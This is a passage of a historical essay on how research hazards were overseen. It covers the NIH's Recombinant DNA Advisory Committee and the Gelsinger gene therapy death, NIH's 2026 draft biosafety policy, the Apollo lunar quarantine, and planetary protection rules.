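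This overlap had a purpose. *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018), an NIH notice proposing to end it, says that the FDA originally handled regulation while NIH provided open discussion. But researchers and companies had to satisfy both agencies and complained about the delay. In 1992 the NIH director approved a "compassionate use" exemption that let doctors treat individual patients who could not wait for the regular review.

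### The committee loses its vote

In 1995 NIH and the FDA outlined an agreement under which the FDA would take over the review of trial plans, and the two agencies would jointly choose which plans the RAC should discuss in public. In 1996 Harold Varmus, the NIH director, proposed abolishing the committee. He kept it after people objected, but the 1997 revision of the NIH Guidelines confirmed that the FDA alone would approve gene therapy trials. The RAC could still discuss a novel trial in public and offer advice.

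Varmus had a reasonable case. By then many proposals were variations on methods the committee had already examined, and a second approval from an agency without regulatory power added little legal protection. It is less clear that he had a good replacement for the RAC's other function, letting people compare trials. Researchers still had to report serious adverse events to NIH, meaning deaths, hospital admissions and other grave medical problems during a trial, whether or not the treatment had caused them. From 1997 the committee's minutes included tables of the reports it received, but these were useful only if researchers sent the reports.

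### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase, a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia. Babies with the severe form often die, but he controlled his milder form with drugs and a strict diet. He volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial that tested the safety of a possible treatment for those babies and was not expected to benefit him. On 13 September 1999, doctors infused a disabled adenovirus, a relative of viruses that cause colds, into the artery supplying his liver. The virus carried a working copy of the enzyme's gene. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died on 17 September.

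FDA investigators found that the researchers had broken their own protocol. Several earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the team should have stopped and consulted the agency. Gelsinger's blood ammonia was above the permitted level shortly before the infusion. The consent form he signed did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of similar viruses. In January 2000 the FDA halted all gene therapy trials at the university's institute. The university settled with the Justice Department in 2005 for about half a million dollars, without admitting wrongdoing.

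NIH then asked everyone running trials with adenovirus vectors to send in any serious adverse events they had not reported. Of the 691 events in total, researchers had reported only 39, or about 6%, to NIH on time, and NIH had not known about the other 652.

These figures do not mean that gene therapy had injured 691 people, since many volunteers had advanced cancer or heart disease and would have become gravely ill anyway. Some researchers had also reported deaths to the FDA but not to NIH. The Washington Post described six such deaths in November 1999, which the investigators attributed to the patients' illnesses. But every event should be reported, whatever its apparent cause, because a single team cannot easily tell a side effect from a disease, and somebody comparing dozens of trials might notice a pattern. NIH could not look for such patterns because it had only 6% of the data.

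### Would a stronger committee have caught it?

The RAC had examined the Pennsylvania trial in public in December 1995, when it still voted on trials. Sheryl Gay Stolberg's *The Biotech Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (New York Times Magazine, 1999) reconstructs the episode. Robert Erickson, a geneticist on the committee, thought the experiment too dangerous for volunteers who were in fairly good health. The researchers had chosen such volunteers because they had received ethical advice that the parents of a dying baby could not give free consent. To win the committee's approval, the researchers agreed to put the virus into the general bloodstream instead of directly into the liver.

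The FDA later reversed this change, reasoning that the virus would reach the liver anyway and that the original route was safer. Stolberg found that nobody told the RAC, which was in such disarray from Varmus's reorganisation that it did not meet for a year. If the RAC had still had to approve major amendments, it would have heard about the switch and could have objected. It might also have noticed that the final consent form lacked the warning about monkeys that was in the version it had reviewed.

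This evidence shows that the loss of authority removed a check on this trial, but not that the check would have saved Gelsinger. The committee had approved the experiment while it still had its full powers, despite Erickson's doubts, and the FDA may have been right about the route. The researchers' most serious failures also came later, when they continued the trial after earlier volunteers fell ill. A committee that votes on a plan before the first patient arrives cannot know about such failures unless the researchers report them.

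Legal power alone did not solve the problem either, since the FDA had plenty of it and did not stop the trial in time. The 1997 changes kept the duty to report adverse events to NIH, so most of the 652 missing reports were violations of a rule still in force. NIH could have threatened researchers' grants, as it had in Cline's case, but it had not been checking whether the reports arrived.

A stronger RAC would have had a fair chance of catching the protocol changes but a poor chance of catching the toxicity. Restoring its vote would have mattered less than assigning someone to collect reports, compare them across trials and penalise people who did not send them. In the 1970s the RAC could rely on researchers who had raised the alarm themselves and were willing to destroy their own plasmids. By the late 1990s it was dealing with competitive medical trials, some commercially backed, and many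 of the people running them apparently treated reporting to NIH as optional.

It is also hard to count Gelsinger's death as a failure of either agency, because one had recently handed its authority to the other and each could point to something the other had failed to do.

In response, the FDA announced a new plan for monitoring trials in 2000, and NIH moved the RAC's advisory review ahead of the local committees' decisions so that those committees would have the national experts' comments. In 2004 NIH opened a public database of gene therapy trials. The FDA acted more forcefully in 2003, when it stopped American trials that used the same type of virus in blood stem cells as a French trial in which children had developed leukaemia. The leukaemia occurred because the viral vector had inserted itself near a gene that controls cell growth. The FDA eased the restrictions later that year. This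 is close to what Collingridge wanted from a correctable decision, and it required a regulator with the power to halt trials.

### The end of protocol review

By 2014 gene therapy had changed enough that the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, questioned whether the field still needed its own national committee. Its review recommended that the RAC examine only exceptional trials. Under the criteria NIH adopted in 2016, a local committee had to conclude that a trial would benefit significantly from the RAC's attention. The trial also had to involve an unfamiliar risk, such as a vector not yet tried in people or animal data from an unproven model.

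Very few trials qualified. NIH cited this in August 2018 when it proposed ending the RAC's review of trials altogether, along with the requirement to report adverse events to NIH. It argued that the FDA had licensed gene therapy products and was issuing detailed guidance, that the federal rules protecting research volunteers had improved, and that a public registry now listed clinical trials. Gene therapy was the only area of clinical research in which researchers had to send the same documents to both agencies. NIH made the change final in April 2019.

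The argument about duplication is persuasive. A review designed for a new and frightening technique should end once the technique is ordinary medicine, and an early oversight body that never gave up its reviews would confirm its critics' complaints. The registry is a weaker substitute. It shows the public that a trial exists, but the results, including side effects, normally appear only after the trial is over, so it does little to help a researcher at another hospital who is about to give a similar vector to a patient. NIH, whose own reporting system researchers had once ignored, eventually chose to rely on the FDA's.

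### What became of the successor

In 2019, NIH rewrote the RAC's charter rather than dissolving the panel, and renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), which would discuss emerging biotechnologies in general. The new committee reviewed no trials and advised NIH on subjects the agency chose. It produced a framework for identifying technologies that deserve public discussion, then reports on gene drives, which spread an inherited trait through a wild population, and on the use of personal data in research.

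Sources disagree about whether the committee still exists. The earlier version of NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page lists a charter filed on 30 June 2023, so its two-year term ran out at the end of June 2025. In May 2025 the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, emailed the members that the committee was ending, according to a STAT article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a federal committee database entry that records the committee's termination in June 2025 as a cost-cutting measure.

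Yet on 4 September Bhattacharya signed a notice re-establishing the committee. NIH's *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025) contains his formal finding that the committee's activities were "in the public interest", and calls a meeting for 29 September. The new charter took effect on 24 September. NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) begins with 25 minutes for a welcome and "Recognition of NExTRAC Accomplishments", which suggests that the meeting was planned as the last. The members then presented two years of work on involving the public in clinical research. Bhattacharya praised the work, and the panel understood that it would not meet again.

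Most likely, the committee lapsed in June and NIH revived it so that it could legally meet and finish its last report, which came out in November 2025. In August 2026 NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page still listed 14 members and a charter that runs until September 2027. So NExTRAC appears to still exist formally but to have stopped work. Its annual cost, according to the charter, is about $421,000, including staff. Abrams counts NExTRAC among 75 advisory committees that the health department terminated in 2025, 49 of them at NIH, and quotes Bhattacharya as assuring the members that its closure "does not represent a diminished commitment" to seeking advice.

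### The draft that would replace the 1976 Guidelines

While NIH was disbanding the committee, it began to replace the rules the committee had written. The NIH director gave two reasons in *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight* (Bhattacharya, 2025): some serious risks did not involve recombinant DNA, and some recombinant DNA work had become so routine that it no longer needed the oversight it received. NIH held six regional listening sessions and collected more than two hundred comments before it published a draft on 19 August 2026.

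The Guidelines apply to a technique. They may cover a laboratory that inserts a harmless gene into a harmless bacterium, but they do not cover one that grows an unmodified, deadly virus, although other federal rules and safety manuals may. This made sense in 1976, when the technique itself was the suspected hazard. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) is based instead on the danger to human health. It covers natural microbes that cause disease, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, toxins, and prions, which are misfolded proteins that can spread and destroy brain tissue.

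| | NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Draft policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings an experiment under the rules | Use of recombinant DNA | A known or potential biohazard to people |
| How NIH enforces them | Conditions on its grants and contracts | The same, extended to all covered research at any institution that takes NIH money |
| Local committee | Checks that the laboratory meets the standard | Assesses the risk and approves the work |
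| National panel of outside experts | RAC | None named |
| Physical containment | Four levels | Four levels |
| Plants | Covered | Not covered |
| Deliberate release outdoors | Prohibited | Outside the policy's scope |

The draft keeps much of the original design. The researcher still makes the first estimate of the danger, and a local committee still checks it. That committee must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, a requirement that dates from 1978. Reviewers should still assume the worst until there is evidence otherwise. For an organism assembled from several sources, for example, they should begin by assuming that every piece of DNA will work as it did in its original host. Compliance is still voluntary for companies that take no NIH money, though the draft encourages it.

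Local committees would gain some freedom. At present, every reduction in containment needs NIH's approval, and the full committee must review each project that needs committee approval. According to NIH's (2026) table comparing the two sets of rules, a committee could in future lower containment for moderately dangerous microbes without NIH's approval and let one member approve routine work. Among gene therapy trials, it would review only those with particular biosafety risks, such as a product that patients might shed or one that can insert itself into their DNA.

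Under the draft, NIH staff would make national decisions, with no formal role for a panel of outside experts. They would set the containment for new or emerging microbes and rule on the first request to relax containment for any of the most dangerous ones. In 2018 NIH had already proposed removing the RAC from the Guidelines, but that proposal still required the director's approval, after 15 days of public comment, for experiments that gave a microbe a medically important drug resistance. The new draft has no such step and does not list drug resistance among the work that needs NIH's approval. Berg's committee had asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment in 1974, and this was the one with the more plausible mechanism of harm. A local committee would still review such experiments, but the change deserves more explanation than NIH has given.

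The proposals on accidents are better. Institutions would have to notify NIH of any infection that someone may have caught in a laboratory, any escape that could endanger the community and any incident in a high-containment laboratory. They would have to do this within 24 hours, or as soon as they learned of it. They would then send a full report within 30 days and post it online. They would report less serious incidents to the local committee, which would also publish its reports. A new national centre would collect confidential accounts of near misses, and NIH could not use these to punish anyone unless the incident had caused an infection or a release.

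NIH lacked this kind of information in both 1976 and 1999. The confidential channel should help, because researchers may hesitate to report a mistake that their university must then publish. But the system relies on institutions to report themselves, and the adenovirus trials showed how badly self-reporting can fail when nobody checks. The draft lets NIH impose conditions on an institution's grants or terminate them. Whether these penalties deter anyone will depend on how often NIH looks for missing reports.

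Experiments under the government's separate policy on dangerous gain-of-function research remain paused while NIH works out how to apply it, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. Comments on the biosafety draft closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after publication, so the successors of the 1976 Guidelines will stay in force until at least June 2027.

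## The Apollo quarantine against lunar microbes, 1963 to 1971

The RAC could only advise NIH, which controlled research money. A few years before NIH created the RAC, another committee dealt with a more speculative hazard, that astronauts would bring living organisms back from the Moon. Several of its members came from agencies that claimed legal power to keep the astronauts out of the United States. The Moon has no microbes, so none harmed anyone. The quarantine is still easier to judge than the RAC's early rules, because any microbes would have travelled with the moon dust, and people could see where the dust went.

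### Why a lifeless Moon still worried biologists

Hardly anyone at NASA expected to find life on the Moon. Its surface has no water and is exposed to vacuum, ultraviolet light, solar particles and extreme swings in temperature. Elbert King, a geologist at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, later said that anyone setting out to design a sterile surface would have come up with the Moon's (W. David Compton, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA history, online copy at Apollo Explorer).

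The warnings came from outside NASA. In 1960 the Space Science Board of the National Academy of Sciences advised precautions against contamination from other worlds, and in 1962 a study group repeated the advice. According to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter 2001), Carl Sagan, then an almost unknown astronomer, argued that lunar microbes might "multiply explosively" on Earth. He admitted that harmful lunar organisms were extremely unlikely, but thought the possible loss was so large that taking any risk would be irresponsible.

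Measles and smallpox, which had killed enormous numbers of people when they reached populations with no immunity, were a partial analogy for the danger. But an organism could do damage without causing disease. In July 1964 the Space Science Board brought together officials from the health, agriculture and wildlife agencies, the Army and NASA. They worried that something harmless on the barren Moon might flourish on Earth and crowd out native life, as crabgrass takes over a lawn. They recommended isolating the astronauts for at least three weeks and examining the rocks behind "absolute biological barriers".

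Their report added that failing to find alien life would not prove there was none. Somebody in Houston wrote "Like witches" beside this sentence. The writer of the note had a point, since no test could prove that life did not exist. But in 1964 nobody had tested any lunar material, and a landing would bring a large amount of it to Earth. The feared harm was speculative, with less evidence behind it than the fear that bacteria might pick up drug resistance in a laboratory.

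### How health and farm agencies gained a say in a space mission

NASA paid little attention to lunar organisms until April 1963, when Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about them at a budget hearing and officials promised to study the matter. The same year, the Kennedy White House issued a memorandum on experiments that might harm the environment. Under it, an agency head had to request the President's approval for such an experiment, even if harm was only possible (Pugel 2017, *Restricted by Whom*).

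Other agencies had older and stronger powers, though Congress had not written the laws behind them with the Moon in mind. The Public Health Service could make and enforce regulations to keep communicable diseases out of the country. The Department of Agriculture controlled the movement of pests and soil. The Department of the Interior was responsible for protecting fish and wildlife, which was relevant because the Apollo capsule would land in the sea.

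The Public Health Service argued for a strict quarantine at a meeting in Houston on 27 September 1965. King argued that rocks from the surface were surely sterile. James Goddard, who ran the Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, asked whether anyone could be certain that nothing survived anywhere on the Moon, perhaps in some sheltered spot, and nobody could. Goddard said that a strict quarantine would be worthwhile even if it cost $50 million. The Houston staff asked whether immigration officers would admit astronauts who had been handled like earlier crews, and he said emphatically that they would not.

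The agencies and NASA set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination early in 1966. David Sencer, Goddard's successor in Atlanta, chaired it. Five or six of its eleven members, depending on the source, came from NASA, and the rest came from the Public Health Service, the two departments and the National Academy of Sciences. NASA had proposed an advisory committee, but the regulatory agencies insisted on deleting "advisory" from the name because they wanted final approval over anything that affected containment.

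The regulatory agencies and NASA took more than eighteen months to agree on what the committee could do. Under the agreement they signed on 24 August 1967, the regulatory agencies promised not to take any action affecting the lunar programme without a unanimous recommendation from the agencies on the committee. NASA was on the committee, so it could block any such action. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might compromise containment, unless mission safety required otherwise. Carter points out that NASA could have stretched this exception to cover almost anything.

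Pugel reports that NASA regarded the committee as advisory and that its terms of reference included no voting procedure. Mangus and Larsen (2004), in *Lunar Receiving Laboratory Project History*, describe a much stronger body that could have postponed the landing by refusing to certify the quarantine laboratory. These accounts are compatible because the committee had given up most of its means of forcing small changes, but its members could still refuse to sign the certificate if they were willing to be seen publicly delaying the Moon landing.

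The arrangement also helped NASA get funding for a laboratory in Houston. A House subcommittee rejected its request for $9.1 million in February 1966. But the Public Health Service supported the project, and no member of Congress wanted to go on record against protecting the Earth from germs. Congress approved $8.1 million that August.

### The voyage home and the open capsule

The committee wanted the capsule to stay sealed from the moment it entered the atmosphere. A crane would lift it onto an aircraft carrier with the crew inside, and the astronauts would walk through a plastic tunnel into an isolation trailer. But in October 1966 planners found that no carrier had a crane rated to lift an occupied capsule in high seas, according to the National Research Council's *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory* (2002). NASA's engineers also feared dropping the capsule or losing it at sea.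 Gus Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 when his Mercury capsule sank.

The committee therefore agreed that the crew could leave the capsule while it was still on the water. It reasoned that the capsule's air system would filter out microbes during the journey home, so only the astronauts might still carry them, and they could wear sealed suits. The committee overlooked the dust that the astronauts would bring into the capsule on their clothes and equipment.

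Early in 1968 the committee reopened the question and learned of another gap. The capsule would release cabin air into the atmosphere at about 10,000 feet. NASA studied a filter for this air but rejected it as too heavy, at 30 pounds. The committee also wanted a filter on the valve that ventilated the capsule while it floated. Deke Slayton, who directed flight crew operations, objected that the cabin would become dangerously hot and full of carbon dioxide within about ten minutes.

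On 7 April 1969 Sencer protested to NASA administrator Thomas Paine that the recovery plan violated the whole idea of containment. Compton's history at Apollo Explorer records that the committee considered recommending a delay. Instead it asked for a filter on later missions, and on the first mission only if fitting one would not delay the launch. Wolf Vishniac, the biologist who represented the Academy, wrote that Apollo was moving "at a pace which we can not stop".

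NASA proposed better housekeeping instead of filters. The astronauts would brush off their suits, leave behind equipment they no longer needed and vacuum the lunar lander. They would keep the air pressure higher in the command module, the part of the spacecraft that returned to Earth, so that air flowed from it into the lander. On the way home they would vacuum again, and the lithium hydroxide canisters that absorbed carbon dioxide would also trap particles from the air. The committee accepted this plan in May.

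Accounts differ on how much dust got into the Apollo 11 lander. Carter says the crew noticed very little loose material there, while other accounts say the dust was so pervasive that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin slept in their helmets and gloves to avoid it. A technician in Houston later found dust on a film magazine, so the cleaning had not removed all of it.

The capsule vented its cabin air on the way down and landed in the Pacific on 24 July. Navy swimmers passed isolation suits through the hatch and sprayed disinfectant around the hatch and vents. The astronauts climbed into a raft, where the swimmers sprayed them with bleach, and a helicopter took them to the carrier USS *Hornet*. Tests had suggested that the respirators in such suits would stop 99.98% of particles 0.3 microns across. The astronauts found salt water inside their suits when they took them off, so the suits probably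 leaked.

The committee was satisfied that no breach had occurred, but this was accurate only in the sense that the recovery had followed a plan that now included opening the capsule in the ocean. IFLScience quotes John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, as saying that "we would have been toast" if the crew had brought back organisms that could reproduce in seawater.

### The trailer and the Lunar Receiving Laboratory

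The mobile quarantine facility was a converted Airstream trailer with room for six people. The *Hornet*'s crew disinfected the deck between the helicopter and the trailer, and a doctor and a technician joined the astronauts inside. President Nixon spoke to them through a window while a helicopter stood ready to evacuate him if the trailer leaked. If containment had failed badly, the carrier would have stayed at sea for the full quarantine. That did not happen, and the trailer reached Houston on 27 July. The trailer stage seems to have been the most successful part of the operation.

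In early 1964 engineers imagined the Lunar Receiving Laboratory as a clean room about ten feet square, where staff would open boxes of rocks. The quarantine requirement turned it into an 86,000-square-foot building with crew quarters, vacuum chambers and rooms full of test animals. Planners estimated that it would cost $9.1 million to build, $7 million to equip and $1.6 million a year to run. In 2020 dollars, these sums are nearly $75 million, $60 million and more than $13 million, according to a 2023 archival study of the quarantine in *Isis* by Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University.

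The building had to keep lunar microbes in and earthly contamination out, which required opposite air pressures. Geologists wanted higher pressure inside so that air would flow away from the rocks, while biologists wanted lower pressure so that any leak would draw air inwards. The biologists prevailed. Workers handled samples through gloves attached to sealed cabinets and a large vacuum chamber, and the building served as a second barrier.

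Scientists at Baylor University's medical school wrote a test protocol of more than 500 pages that called for exposing plants, animals, eggs and tissue cultures to lunar material and watching for disease. Geologists complained that this would waste precious rock. According to Compton's account, reproduced by Apollo Explorer, Vishniac helped simplify the tests by arguing that any alien organisms would reach Earth eventually if exploration continued, so the laboratory should look only for infectious ones. The committee settled on about 1.2 kilograms of material for the tests, or 5% of the expected haul.

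In late 1968 an inspection team under John Hodge, a NASA engineer, listed 140 deficiencies at the laboratory. During a month-long simulation in March 1969, no part of the laboratory finished its work without breaking containment. Sencer told Paine that the agencies could not certify the building without drastic changes, and listed 22. This threat worked better than his protest about the capsule. Robert Gilruth, the director of the Houston centre, put his assistant Richard Johnston in charge of certification, and Johnston imposed written procedures and stricter management.

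It is unclear how much safer the laboratory became. Mangus and Larsen call another simulation in June a success overall. According to the National Research Council's chronology, technical staff considered it as unsatisfactory as the March simulation, but the interim director declared it a success.

Hodge had suggested testing the barriers with the microbe that causes Q fever, which spreads easily through the air but seldom kills. NASA's managers objected strongly, and the committee agreed that the test might make much of Houston ill, which was a sensible reason not to use Q fever. But there was also no independent check that NASA had made the changes the committee's inspectors requested. The heads of the test areas certified their own readiness, and the last one signed less than 24 hours before the capsule landed.

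### Who was exposed, and how the crew got out

The first exposure in the laboratory happened before the astronauts arrived. Terry Slezak, a NASA photographic technician, handled a film magazine that Armstrong had dropped on the Moon and found black dust on his hand. He and five other men in the room had to decontaminate themselves and go into quarantine.

Staff then recorded several smaller failures. A sample bag leaked on 27 July, and a glove tore on a quail cage the next day. On 31 July more gloves ruptured, sending two technicians into quarantine. On 6 August an autoclave, which sterilises equipment with steam, leaked and sprayed four people. By then 19 people were in isolation, including the crew and their support staff, and NASA did not tell the public about most of them.

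Carter counts two breaks in containment and six quarantined laboratory workers. Degroot's study found many more, and the Deccan Herald's report on it gives the number of exposed workers as 24. Even that number may be too low, since the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Quarantine of Apollo Lunar Samples* (2002) concludes that many breaches went unreported.

Under the release rules, NASA's administrator and the committee's regulatory members would release the astronauts if they showed no sign of infection 21 days after their first exposure and the biological tests found nothing. Any unexplained illness would be referred to a medical team. If the samples contained a microbe that might be alien, the committee could keep the samples behind the barrier or have them sterilised before release.

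The astronauts stayed healthy and left quarantine in the second week of August. Their samples harmed none of the test organisms, although some plants grew faster in lunar soil. Outside scientists began receiving the lunar rocks on 12 September.

The rules also required staff to break quarantine if the capsule began to sink, if a serious fire broke out in the crew's quarters or if an astronaut had a medical emergency that the laboratory could not handle. Sagan and the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that, under the medical exception, an astronaut who became gravely ill from a lunar infection would leave isolation for a hospital when isolation mattered most.

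### Why the containment failed

The National Research Council judged the quarantine "a failure". In its view, any lethal organisms in the lunar material would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific and Houston.

It attributes much of this to the timetable. President Kennedy had promised a landing by the end of the decade. NASA spent two years planning the laboratory but planned for quarantine only in the second. Construction took another year, which left two years to hire and train staff and get untried equipment working. The Academy had first warned of the risk in 1960. If NASA had acted on that warning, engineers might have designed the capsule with filters and a stronger lifting point. By the time the committee first met in 1966, changing the capsule risked delaying the landing and endangering the crew.

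Apollo's priorities also worked against containment. One written guideline put human life above quarantine, and NASA slides describe an aim of keeping the programme's operations "least compromised". The National Research Council is fairly sympathetic, noting that NASA had been told to land people on the Moon and bring them home. But it recommends that the managers of a future Mars mission not be able to overrule planetary protection for convenience.

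Many of the laboratory's scientists and technicians thought the precautions were pointless. Persa Bell, the physicist who managed the laboratory, openly called quarantine a waste of time and money, and he and the head of the quarantine programme eventually stopped speaking to each other. Staff in Houston found it even harder to take a torn glove seriously because they knew that NASA had already opened the capsule and let the cabin air out over the Pacific. Hodge later described the quarantine after splashdown as "really kind of a game".

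Degroot adds that NASA's public assurances went well beyond what its officials believed in private. In June 1969 the colonel in charge of lunar receiving operations told reporters that the facilities surpassed the state of the art, while the committee was still dealing with serious gaps. Degroot writes in his paper that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed." *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not* summarises his evidence that the agency knew its protocol was probably inadequate.

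These causes explain why the committee did not achieve containment, even though it included the right experts and had several agencies' legal powers behind it. It did change what NASA did. Without it, NASA would probably have built a much simpler laboratory and used no trailer or isolation suits. But the committee did not control the most important decisions, which were about the design of the capsule and the date of the launch.

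### Was a partial quarantine good enough?

Some participants thought even this much was excessive. Christopher Kraft, a NASA flight controller, called the programme stupid and blamed it on "a few scientists crying wolf". A more moderate defence of NASA is that partial measures were proportionate to such a remote danger. Bryan Erb, the laboratory's assistant manager, considered the quarantine reasonably rigorous, and Mangus and Larsen think the laboratory performed extremely well given how little time NASA had to build it.

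NASA's own odds can be used to test this defence. In March 1966 George Mueller, who ran its manned space flight office, told Congress that the chance of bringing back something deadly was one in a hundred million. Later that year he said one in a billion. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969, so if the organism killed everyone, the expected number of deaths was 36 on the first estimate and 3.6 on the second. The laboratory cost about $15 million to build and equip. If it removed the whole risk, that was roughly $400,000 or $4 million for each expected life saved. The lower figure looks like good value, while the higher one is debatable by the standards of the 1960s.

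The quarantine removed only part of the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous organism had a 60% chance of escaping at sea and, if it did not, a 50% chance of escaping in Houston. The chance of containing it was then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, so each expected life saved cost five times as much as it would have if containment were certain. A perfect laboratory would have raised the chance of containment only to 40%, while keeping the capsule sealed would have raised it to 50% with the same laboratory.

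NASA's odds do not support its ranking of priorities either. Suppose that lifting the closed capsule carried a 10% chance of killing all three astronauts, which is surely too high. The expected loss would then be 0.3 lives. On Mueller's lower estimate, keeping the capsule sealed would be expected to save more lives than that if it removed more than a twelfth of the contamination risk. The engineers' choice makes sense only if they thought the real odds were much smaller than the ones Mueller gave Congress. They probably did, and they were right, but then NASA should have told Congress.

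None of these odds were based on data, and the calculations leave out future generations and other species, so they cannot show whether the quarantine was worthwhile. They do show that it was hard to defend both the cost of the laboratory and the decision to open the capsule.

Vishniac exaggerated when he said that opening the capsule made the rest of the programme pointless. A microbe that spread only through close contact between people would have been unlikely to infect anyone from the open ocean, and the trailer and crew quarters could have done a great deal to contain it.

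Another defence is that the experts had never promised more than delay. The participants in the 1964 conference accepted that no procedure would catch every organism, and they hoped to hold back an infection until scientists could develop a vaccine or some other protection. Three weeks of isolation for the crew served that aim, since it would have revealed a fast-acting disease before the astronauts went home. But the medical exception weakened the isolation, and the plan would not have delayed an organism that could live in the sea. Delay was a reasonable goal, and the committee could fairly have defended a plan that achieved it, but NASA instead told the public that it was taking all precautions.

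### How the quarantine ended

NASA relaxed the rules gradually. When the Apollo 12 crew returned in November 1969, they wore flight suits and respirators instead of the hot isolation suits. In January 1970, after two landings with no sign of disease, the committee advised NASA's administrator to stop quarantining crews but keep testing the samples. The following month, the Academy's Space Science Board reviewed the quarantine policy and found no reason to end it.

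NASA therefore kept the quarantine. In March microbiologists in the laboratory reported that bacteria had died within ten hours of contact with dust from below the lunar surface, which produced headlines about a killer in the Moon's soil. Apollo 13 did not land on the Moon, and the Apollo 14 crew went through quarantine early in 1971. NASA dropped the requirement that May, when it had brought back about a quarter, by weight, of the lunar material that the Apollo missions would return. Biological testing of samples continued through the last landing in 1972.

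The quarantine ended sixteen months after the committee advised ending it. NIH took about as long to loosen its rules after scientists agreed that its standard laboratory bacterium was harmless. The quarantine delay did less damage because it affected only one completed landing. The evidence for ending the quarantine was good, though limited. Samples from three sites had produced no infection, and all matched what geologists had said about the lunar surface from the start.

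The only microbe the laboratory's scientists reported finding came from Earth. The Apollo 12 astronauts had retrieved a camera from Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had spent more than two years on the Moon. In 1970, tests found *Streptococcus mitis*, a harmless bacterium from the human mouth and throat, inside the camera. Scientists concluded that a technician had breathed on it before launch, which raised questions about forward contamination, an issue NASA's planetary protection office and international rules had addressed since 1958. But because the laboratory's barriers often leaked, the bacterium may have come from the people who examined the camera in Houston.

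## NASA's planetary protection office and the international rules since 1958

In 1956, a year before Sputnik, the International Astronautical Federation tried to coordinate efforts to prevent forward contamination. In 1958 the International Council for Science formed a committee on the subject, which recommended a code of conduct for space missions. The council accepted the advice and set up the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), whose guidelines space agencies still use. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) gives the fullest short history of what followed.

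The main concern was to protect scientific research. If a lander carries bacteria to Mars and its instruments then detect life, nobody can be sure which planet the life came from. NASA still defines the aim narrowly. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2025) explain in *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update* that the policy exists to prevent false detections of life on other worlds and a biological threat to Earth. They say their office is not "the Mars Protection Agency", and rubbish left on Mars is outside its scope.

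It was plausible from the start that spacecraft could carry microbes from Earth to other worlds, because the people who build spacecraft shed microbes. Whether those microbes could grow there was speculative in 1958 and largely still is.

### Rules before landings

On 14 September 1959, the day after the Soviet probe Luna 2 became the first spacecraft to hit the Moon, the National Academy of Sciences' Space Science Board advised NASA to sterilise its probes. NASA sent a guideline to its field centres a month later. In 1963 it established an Office of Planetary Quarantine. It renamed the office Planetary Protection in 1976, the year NASA first landed on Mars. The head of the office is the planetary protection officer.

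The 1963 policy set different requirements for Mars, Venus and the Moon. A flight past Mars had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the planet, and a flight past Venus less than a 1 in 100 chance. NASA would sterilise Mars landers after assembling them, while lunar craft needed only clean rooms and surface disinfectant.

The lunar rule was already less strict than NASA's earlier approach. NASA had tried baking the parts of its Ranger Moon probes at 125°C for 24 hours. Engineers put a test battery through the planned heating and installed it in Ranger 1. A week later it erupted and sprayed electrolyte around the inside of the spacecraft. Rangers 3, 4 and 5 all failed in 1962, and a board of inquiry recommended giving up heat sterilisation. The board also found faults in quality control, so heat may not have been the main cause. NASA dropped this expensive precaution within about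 a year of finding that it might be causing missions to fail.

Joshua Lederberg and Carl Sagan wanted strong measures to protect other planets from Earth's microbes and Earth from any alien ones. Some biologists thought the whole effort excessive. Norman Horowitz, who advised the Academy alongside Lederberg and Sagan, wrote to Lederberg in 1960 that the danger from alien germs was minor beside the "potential benefits to mankind of unhampered traffic with the planets". Lederberg and Sagan won the argument, and both kinds of protection became policy.

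### From treaty to clean room

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 turned the scientists' custom into law. Article IX requires countries exploring other worlds to avoid "harmful contamination" of those worlds and adverse changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, and to adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. Article VI requires each country to authorise and continually supervise the space activities of its companies and other private bodies.

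The Outer Space Treaty does not define harmful contamination or set numerical limits for it. COSPAR publishes such limits, and each space agency then writes its own requirements. NASA's current requirements are in its *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021).

| Link in the chain | What it contains | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | A general duty to avoid harmful contamination and to supervise private missions | Every country that has joined, under international law |
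| COSPAR policy | Mission categories and numerical limits | Nobody, legally |
| NASA requirements | Documents, inspections and approvals for each mission | NASA staff; contractors and grantees, if their agreements include them |
| Conditions on NASA's help | "Reasonable efforts" to take measures like COSPAR's or NASA's | Foreign agencies and companies that use NASA's money, hardware, data or tracking |

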